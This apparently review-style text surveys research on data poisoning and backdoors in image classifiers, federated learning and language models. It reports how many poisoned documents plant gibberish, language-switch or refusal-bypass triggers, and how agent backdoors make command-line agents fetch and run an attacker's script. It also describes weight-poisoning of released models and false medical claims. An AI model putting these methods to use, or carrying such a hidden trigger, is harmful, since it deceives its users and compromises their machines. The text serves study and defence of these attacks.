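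On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network (a type of image classifier) had a clean accuracy of 99.13%. Poisoned data lowered its accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. A direct change to the weights of relative size 1 lowered it by 86.15 points, leaving the network close to guessing, and a change half that size lowered it by 24.78 points. The poisoned data moved the weights by a relative 0.74, farther than the smaller direct change, so the data attack was limited by the direction of the movement rather than the distance.

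Part of this gap came from a weak data attack. Lu and colleagues built a stronger one, Gradient Canceling, which uses the directly edited model as its target. It starts with ordinary training examples and adjusts their features until the total gradient at the target weights is as close to zero as possible. The developer then trains from scratch on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The table shows the points of accuracy lost, with the amount of poison given as a percentage of the clean data.

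| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | TGDA, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Direct change used as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
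| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

For the convolutional network, the same 3% of poison now lowered accuracy by 9.55 points, more than eight times as much as before. This drop should be compared with the 24.78 points from the smaller direct change, not the 86.15 from the larger one, because the smaller change was the target for Gradient Canceling. Larger changes do more damage but need more poison. When Lu and colleagues set more distant targets, the gradient did not shrink to zero even with as much poison as clean data, and the attack failed to reproduce those targets.

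According to the threshold, reaching the exact target weights for the convolutional network should take poison equal to about 98% of the clean data. Yet 10% was enough for four-fifths of the damage. The threshold limits which exact weights an attacker can reach, but an attacker who only wants a bad model can settle for weights near the target. The 98% is also an estimate from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues used because it predicted their results better. The limit they could prove for ten classes is about four times lower, and for neural networks, exceeding the limit doesn't guarantee success.

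Some of the poisoned images also had pixel values not found in any real image in the dataset. After the researchers clipped the values to the normal range, the loss at 3% fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) applies the same threshold to attacks on a single test input. The method changes a clean model's weights directly until the model gives the wrong answer on that input, then calculates how much poisoned data it would take to produce those weights. This gives a rough comparison of how hard different inputs are to attack, without running any attack. Many other settings of the weights would give the same wrong answer, and some might take less poisoned data, so the calculated amount isn't the minimum the attack needs.

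### Backdoors and general damage need different amounts

An attacker who wants a backdoor cares even less about exact weights. In the two-weight example, one record with a trigger was enough to set b to 10, however many clean records there were. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models and a common type of neural network. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution, but here the attacker needs only general facts, such as the size of the dataset, the largest possible input and some training settings.

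To poison a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction in input space and adds one very large training example along it, with the label the attacker wants. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean example, so the clean data hardly counteract the planted one. The attacker can later add a multiple of the planted example to any input as a trigger, which makes the classifier output the attacker's label. If the clean data don't vary at all along the chosen direction, a poisoned linear model gives the same outputs on clean inputs as a model trained only on clean data.

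The proof requires an example whose size grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. Outlier filters are designed to catch such examples, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether the attack would evade them. In their tests on standard datasets, examples much smaller than the proof requires still achieved a 100% attack success rate. When the size of the examples is fixed, the share of the data that is poisoned matters more. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) derives a curve in which a backdoor's success rises sharply with that share and then levels off. An image classifier poisoned with small squares in the corner of images followed a similar curve.

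General damage behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how fast a model's performance on clean data declines as the poisoning rate ε grows. For smooth losses with a well-defined minimum, they proved that small amounts of poison shift the weights by approximately

−ε × (poisoned gradient at the clean weights) / curvature

In models with many weights, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. The one-weight model is simple enough for the formula to be exact. Its curvature is 1, and at the clean weight of 1 the planted record gives a gradient of 1 − 11 = −10. A poisoning rate of 0.1 therefore shifts the weight by 1, from 1 to 2, and raises the loss on clean data by 0.5. A rate of 0.2 shifts it by 2 and raises the loss by 2. The increase in loss is proportional to the square of the rate, so doubling the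 rate quadruples the increase, and a very small rate causes almost none.

The formula also helps explain why backdoors need less poison. Where the clean loss is nearly flat, its curvature is close to zero, so a little poison moves the weights a long way. The theorem excludes completely flat directions, such as the direction of b in the two-weight model, where any poisoning rate above zero gives the full backdoor. This fits with reports, which Halder and colleagues cite, that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor a language model.

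Halder and colleagues found that their own language models didn't follow the quadratic rule. They pretrained models on randomly corrupted text and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean text. They measured the damage by how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. It grew as a power of the poisoning rate, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training length. A smooth loss with a proper minimum can't produce such a law. They suggest that it arises because rare examples have a very large influence and because training stops before it has settled in every direction. They derived fractional powers exactly in a simplified regression model, but the explanation is still a hypothesis for language models.

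### The equivalence theorem for federated learning

In federated learning, false updates look much stronger than corrupted local data, because model replacement can overwrite a shared model in a single round. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the two attacks can reach the same shared models. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for participants who may send anything at all.)

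Their theorem applies to personalised federated learning, where every user keeps a local model and the server keeps a shared one. Training minimises the sum, over all users, of

loss of the local model on the user's data + penalty for the distance between the local and the shared model

If an attacker can bring the shared model to a target with false gradients that converge to a fixed value, then some dataset can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target. The reverse also holds, so each attack can at least approach any target the other can reach.

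The proof links false gradients to poisoned data through a third attack, in which the attacker freezes their local model at a chosen value and otherwise follows the rules. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this a "model attack". This is another use of the word, since the attacker changes only their own local copy. The first step of the proof turns the false gradient into a frozen local model that produces the same gradient. The second step turns that model into data: the attacker takes many random inputs, labels them with the frozen model's answers and lets the official program learn from them.

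In the earlier one-weight model, suppose that the penalty is the squared distance and that nine honest users have so much data that their local weights stay at 1. The attacker wants a shared weight of 2. There, each honest user contributes a gradient of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, for a total of 18, so a false gradient of −18 would keep the shared weight at 2. A local weight fixed at 11 produces that gradient, because 2 × (2 − 11) = −18. If the attacker fills the local dataset with enough records of 11, the unmodified official program learns a local weight very close to 11.

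The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every user's loss is convex, and the learning rate is constant.
- The attacker can supply as much data as the attack needs.
- Local models are recoverable, which means that a user who labels enough data with some model will get approximately that model back from training.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the last property for linear and logistic regression. Their theorem is consistent with the threshold for logistic regression because it allows any amount of poisoned data.

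The attacker may need many poisoned examples or only a few. In linear regression one is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. If the examples are of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. In a test on MNIST, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker's target model classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. An attack with 2,000 crafted images worked against the squared-distance penalty. A penalty based on unsquared distance limits how strongly any one user can influence the shared model, and it stopped the attacker's gradient attack in the same setting.

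Deep networks generally don't satisfy the third assumption, because many different weight settings produce the same labels, so the labels can't be used to identify the weights. The theorem still applies if the developer fine-tunes only the last layer and freezes the rest, but the attacker must then also find inputs for which the frozen layers produce the required values.

Later work found that the attacks differ even for convex losses. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyzes stability, which is how much a trained model's loss can change when one honest example changes. A less stable method has a weaker guarantee of good performance on new data. When f of n participants are corrupt and the server discards suspicious updates, data poisoning worsens stability by a term of the order of f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates worsen it by at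 least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the participants are corrupt. As the corrupt share approaches half, the first term approaches 1 and the second grows without limit. The proof depends on attackers who see the other participants' updates and react to them, whereas a data poisoner chooses a dataset in advance.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which compares the final models that training can produce when the honest data are fixed. But it means a defence built for arbitrary updates may be the wrong one for poisoned data. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng and Li (2024) studied attackers who can only corrupt labels. When the participants' data differ enough, a plain average withstands these attackers better than the leading robust methods do.

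### Turning false gradients into images

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether data can imitate false gradients in networks whose loss isn't convex. Comparisons between data poisoning and gradient attacks are often unfair, because papers usually let the gradient attacker react at every training step but make the data poisoner choose everything beforehand. Bouaziz and colleagues let both react. Their attacker knows the current weights and the training method at every step but can't see the clean batch, so it estimates the batch's gradient from a separate dataset of the same kind.

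The attacker first computes a harmful gradient. In the most successful version, called Little is Enough, this is the average clean gradient shifted by a multiple of its normal variation, chosen so that the result doesn't look like an outlier. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of images until the gradient they produce is as close as possible to the harmful one. Researchers first developed this technique, gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private training data from the updates they send. Those updates came from real images, but there may be no image that produces a given harmful gradient. Each image in CIFAR-10, the dataset used in these tests, has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network.

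The data attack still worked against plain gradient descent. When poison made up 1% of every batch, three of four runs diverged and the network became useless, even though every poisoned image was a valid image file. At 5%, the attack also got past a filter that discards unusual gradients.

With Adam, a popular training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, the network did not collapse. Its best validation accuracy was 67.1% without an attack (after four passes through the data), 66.3% with 1% poison (after six passes), and 62.1% with 20% poison (after 22 passes). The gradient attacker, with the same knowledge and the same 1% share, held the Adam-trained network to about 10%, the score expected from guessing among ten classes. So data poisoning could do as much harm as false gradients with one training method, but did far less with Adam. Vision transformers,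 a newer type of image network, were also vulnerable under Adam, but the attack was less successful and needed more poison.

This attacker is much more powerful than someone who posts bad web pages. The attacker has to make new poison at every step to suit weights that most outsiders never see. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their result as a worst case and leave attackers who only have a substitute model to future work. A worst case is still useful to a defender who wants a proof of safety. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows all the training data and the weights at every iteration.

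### Are federated attackers realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of the research on federated attacks assumes unrealistic attackers. Leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of the participants. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations. To control 25% of them, an attacker would need 250 million phones.

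Shejwalkar and colleagues went through the possible combinations of attacker knowledge and access and found only two that matter in practice. One is a data poisoner who knows nothing about the model and prepares the poison in advance. The other is a model poisoner who controls the software on some devices, sees the shared model and adapts the false updates as training goes on. The researchers then designed stronger attacks of both kinds and ran them against a plain average, with 0.1% of participants corrupt for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

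| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The model poisoners did more damage on all three datasets with a tenth as many participants. On a service as large as Gboard, however, even 0.01% of the phones would be 100,000. Simple defences removed most of the effect. With robust averaging and 1% of participants corrupt, either attack lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and capping the size of updates protected about as well as more elaborate methods.

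Farhadkhani and colleagues presented their theorem partly as a reply to this criticism. False gradients may be unrealistic when trustworthy companies own the machines, but anyone with an account can supply false data, and the theorem shows that false data can produce the same models. They add that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

The reply makes a good case for taking federated data poisoning seriously, but it doesn't refute the measurements. The theorem assumes an attacker who can supply unlimited data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each participant contributes is a highly effective defence against data poisoning. An attacker could get around such a limit with fake accounts if the service lets them take part in training, but would need many of them. The measurements cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor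 can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the measurements don't show how many participants an attacker would need to plant one.

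## Experiments that poison the training data of language models

Someone who posts poisoned text on the web doesn't know how large the next training set will be. If a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. If it requires a fixed number of documents, the attacker doesn't need to add more when the developer adds clean text. Many earlier experiments reported only a poisoning rate, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

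### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

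The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a short trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is improbable. Text is already visibly broken at a rise of 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

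The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison.

The three counts are far apart, so the number needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size. It might even double from the smallest model to the largest without these results revealing it. But if the attack required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, the number would have to grow more than twentyfold, and the experiment rules that out for this backdoor.

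Souly and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of open models with public intermediate checkpoints, for tests that needed less compute. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned passages the model had seen. The timing of the poisoning made little difference. Four batches of only poisoned passages were enough to teach the switch whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its training.

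Four such batches hold about 4,000 passages, far more than 250. The attack needed more passages when each batch was densely packed with them, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must train on poisoned passages for a certain number of successive steps. If so, the number of passages is partly a proxy for the number of steps.

The models are small by current standards, and writing gibberish is easy to learn. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000007% of the tokens, far below the rates in the experiment.

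### Fine-tuning gives the same pattern with different counts

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switched its answers to German worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

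The researchers also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results. According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. Such fits are sensitive to the choice of formula, but the learning rate clearly mattered more than the dataset size. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

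In the Llama experiment, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, for every poisoned example. They then enlarged the dataset with only harmless examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data barely weaken the attack, but it doesn't test what happens when closely related clean data outnumber the poisoned examples.

*SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden backdoors in open-weight agents (models that act through software tools), provides evidence that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor with at least 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the dataset. Backdoors this reliable became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean examples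 helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can be nearly independent of dataset size and still vary widely between attacks. It also depends on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion. Larger models generally learn more from each example, including poisoned ones.

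### Fading and survival in later training

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not survive later stages of training. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all produced backdoors with nearly 100% success, but these backdoors weakened at different speeds. A high success rate right after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

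Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. They did not test a realistic sequence of later training stages, so a backdoor planted with 250 documents may not persist in a finished product.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, so the poison imitated the formats of five other models.

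Three of the four attacks still worked after the later training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of cases. Another made it repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or state a false comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but it had no measurable effect on safety after the later training. The trigger still changed the output, but often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour.

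Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack, and it still survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. The later 250-document experiment used 420,000 tokens, which is of the same order. But because Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, their result can't show whether the attack's survival depended on the proportion of poisoned tokens or their number.

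### From gibberish to commands on a user's machine

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in agents that write commands for a computer's command line. The attack aims to make the agent respond to the trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

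The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on example answers, on preference pairs and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, using only clean data in these later stages. They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

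They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the attack in sample conversations. Others stated it as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a software update note saying that a certain path calls for the attacker's command. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs, measured after all later training.

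| Trigger and style of poison | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, stated as fact | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, stated as fact | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With one response per request, as a user would normally get, instead of 32, the 92.7% rate falls to 50.9% and the 10.5% rate falls to 1.8%. A rate of 50.9% would still be a very serious failure in a real product. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary prompts, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

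In the 4-billion-weight models with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage, because fine-tuning taught the models the conversation format in which they could act on the poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that plain statements work better than demonstrations because they teach the model a false belief, which clean conversations don't correct. Clean conversations may more easily overwrite the pattern of response that demonstrations teach.

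The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because the file-path trigger may be stronger but was also tested under easier conditions. The file-path tests were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The rare-string tests deliberately excluded such requests, so the agent had to insert the command into an unrelated task.

The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 250, it failed at every model size. In the 4-billion-weight model, 2,500 documents with the rare string gave a success rate of 1.4% in 32 tries. This is consistent with the earlier finding about 250 documents, because that experiment tested an easier behaviour and involved no later training. The documents in the agent experiment were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of them hold roughly as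 many tokens as 250 of the longer ones.

These runs also don't show that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor an agent stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. The middle model averaged only 4.0% when trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset. Each low-dose result comes from a single training run, and the repeated runs at a dose of 0.1% varied widely, so chance could explain much of the difference. A backdoor for agents can survive the whole training process, but we don't know how many documents it would take in a much larger model.

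### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened the attack or had no effect on it. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the poisoned data had no effect until clean data was added.

Their main experiment relies on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that doesn't visibly contain it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists of numbers, so the poisoned data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on this mixture, the model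 gave German answers to 72% of general questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

Longer training didn't explain the result, because another copy trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the one trained on the mixture still gave no German answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced a success rate of at most 4%. In a dataset of fixed size, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

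Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the German then doesn't show up in general conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to account for it. For a general question that contains the trigger, the expected share of the trait is

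L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

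The formula fits several other findings. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. But the formula doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough on their own to backdoor another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples used outdated bird names in answers to users called Michael. Adding examples with modern names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when a prompt mentioned Michael. In another test, training on a mix of honest answers and answers that cheated a grading program produced a weak form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. In a third test, on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers put a white patch on some of the digits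 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch then made the classifier read 9.8% of other digits as 7s, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. An ordinary pretraining dataset probably supplies the necessary contrast, since nearly all of its text lacks the trigger. The documents used to train models to write gibberish also contained this contrast within themselves, because each began with normal text and turned to gibberish only after the trigger. In fine-tuning, however, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find it harmless, add it to the rest of the data and create a backdoor.

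The order of the data also seems to matter. Closely related clean examples strengthened the backdoor when the researchers mixed them with the poison, but in the simulated safety training, related examples that came afterwards nearly removed it. These results came from different models and behaviours, so they don't establish a general rule. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same poison and clean examples, mixing them for one copy and putting the poison first for the other.

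### False medical claims at 0.001%

An attacker may want a model to repeat something false to everyone, rather than only in response to a backdoor's trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In the Pile, a large public training dataset, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of these fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

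Even when false text made up only 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained false information. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the study's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 false articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, and TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting fixed them.

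The effect is much smaller than a successful backdoor's, but it can reach any user who asks about the topic. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the lead researchers work, reports that checking answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

The researchers also estimated that attacking a 70-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. That is 20 times the original 2,000 articles for a dataset 20 times as large, so they assumed that success depends on the proportion of poisoned articles in the training data rather than their number. If it depends on the number, 2,000 articles would still be enough. The experiments don't show which is right for false claims.

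### Reconciling the counts with the theory

The table compares the pretraining experiments by the amount of poisoned data. "Within 32 tries" means that at least one of 32 responses contained the attacker's command.

| Experiment | Intended behaviour | Poison | Approximate tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 420,000 | Worked at every size, before later training |
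| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of the data | 1 million | Survived later training |
| Alber and colleagues | False claims about vaccines | 2,000 articles | 1 million | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a rare string | 2,500 documents | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a file path | About 500,000 documents | 100 million | 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries |

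Only the first experiment varied the size of the dataset enough to test whether the behaviour it studied depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data, and the results clearly favoured the number. This seems to conflict with the theory, in which some harmful weights can't be reached unless the ratio of poisoned to clean data exceeds a threshold.

The two results probably answer different questions, though this explanation is reasoning that no experiment has yet confirmed for language models. The threshold applies to one particular set of weights, and a backdoor doesn't require those exact weights. The threshold is also high only when those weights get many clean examples wrong. A backdoored model gets the clean examples right, so the clean gradient at its weights is close to zero and the poison has little to cancel.

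The earlier two-weight model can explain why the attack takes hundreds of documents rather than one. In that model, the weight b affects the output only when the trigger is present, and the poison pulls it towards 10. Suppose that the clean data hold the other weight at 1 and that each poisoned step uses only the poisoned record. Each poisoned step then reduces the distance between b and 10 by a fraction equal to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, b reaches 9 after 22 poisoned steps, and at 0.01 it takes about 230. Clean steps in between don't change b, so the result depends on the number of poisoned steps, not the total size of the dataset. The two-weight model would also explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poison at lower learning rates.

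Real triggers aren't this separate from everything else a model learns. Safety training without the trigger still weakened some backdoors. In the German experiment, too, success fell again once there was so much clean data that batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The number of poisoned examples needed should therefore stay roughly constant only while the clean data rarely contradict the poison.

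False claims about vaccines are different because the dataset contains much correct text on the same subject. If the reasoning holds, the number of false articles needed to poison the dataset should grow with the number of correct ones, and adding text on other subjects should not make poisoning harder.

Researchers could test this explanation with backdoors by keeping the poisoned documents fixed and adding different clean text to two copies of the dataset. One copy would get text containing the trigger followed by normal writing, and the other would get ordinary text without the trigger. The first addition should raise the number of poisoned documents needed, and the second should hardly change it. If ordinary text raised it just as much, the explanation would be wrong. Researchers could also take a backdoored model and a clean model trained from the same starting point, and measure the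 gradient of the loss on clean data at the backdoored model's weights, in the direction of the clean model. A strong pull towards the clean model would also count against the explanation.

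## Experiments that change the weights of a finished model

Lu and colleagues ruined an image classifier by writing altered weights directly into it, but they aimed only to reduce its accuracy. A backdoor is harder to write because the model must still work normally on inputs that don't trigger it. Some attackers find suitable weights by training on poisoned examples, so they still depend on bad data even though the victim never sees it. Others compute the weight change from a few examples, and some methods need no data from the task.

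### Retraining a released model

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attack in which a distributor retrains BERT, an early language model from Google, on poisoned examples and publishes the weights. The victim downloads them and fine-tunes the model on clean data to classify film reviews, offensive posts or spam. The triggers were rare, meaningless strings.

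The distributor's main problem is that the victim's fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. In one small training step, the attack's loss changes by about

−learning rate × (attack gradient · fine-tuning gradient)

where the dot stands for the inner product. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the attack's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such conflicts when they retrained the model. Where the distributor didn't have the victim's data, they estimated the fine-tuning gradient from a public dataset for a similar task.

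When IMDb film reviews were the stand-in, ordinary poisoned retraining left a backdoor that worked on only 14.5% of triggered reviews after the victim's fine-tuning. Adding the penalty raised this to 99.8%, with clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. When Yelp or Amazon reviews were the stand-in, ordinary retraining already reached 100%, so the penalty isn't always necessary.

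More aggressive fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. When the victim used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size, even the strongest version of the attack worked on only 50% to 63% of triggered reviews. Spam filters were also harder to attack. The best attack that kept the filter accurate got 58% of triggered spam through. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such obvious signs of what it is that a trigger can't easily outweigh them.

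Someone who only supplies data can't add this penalty, because the developer chooses the loss. A distributor therefore has an advantage over a data poisoner even when both use the same poisoned examples.

A distributor could even plant unwanted behaviour that appears only after the user changes the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack in which the model behaves normally until the user's fine-tuning switches on the planted behaviour. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data. However, the researchers who designed this attack tested it only on models of up to 3 billion weights, and it succeeded much less often when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. In a related attack, the behaviour appears when the user stores the weights at lower precision to fit the model on a smaller machine.

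### A layer as a store of associations

Model editing began as a way to study and correct what a language model has memorised. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the name in the prompt, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle", then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

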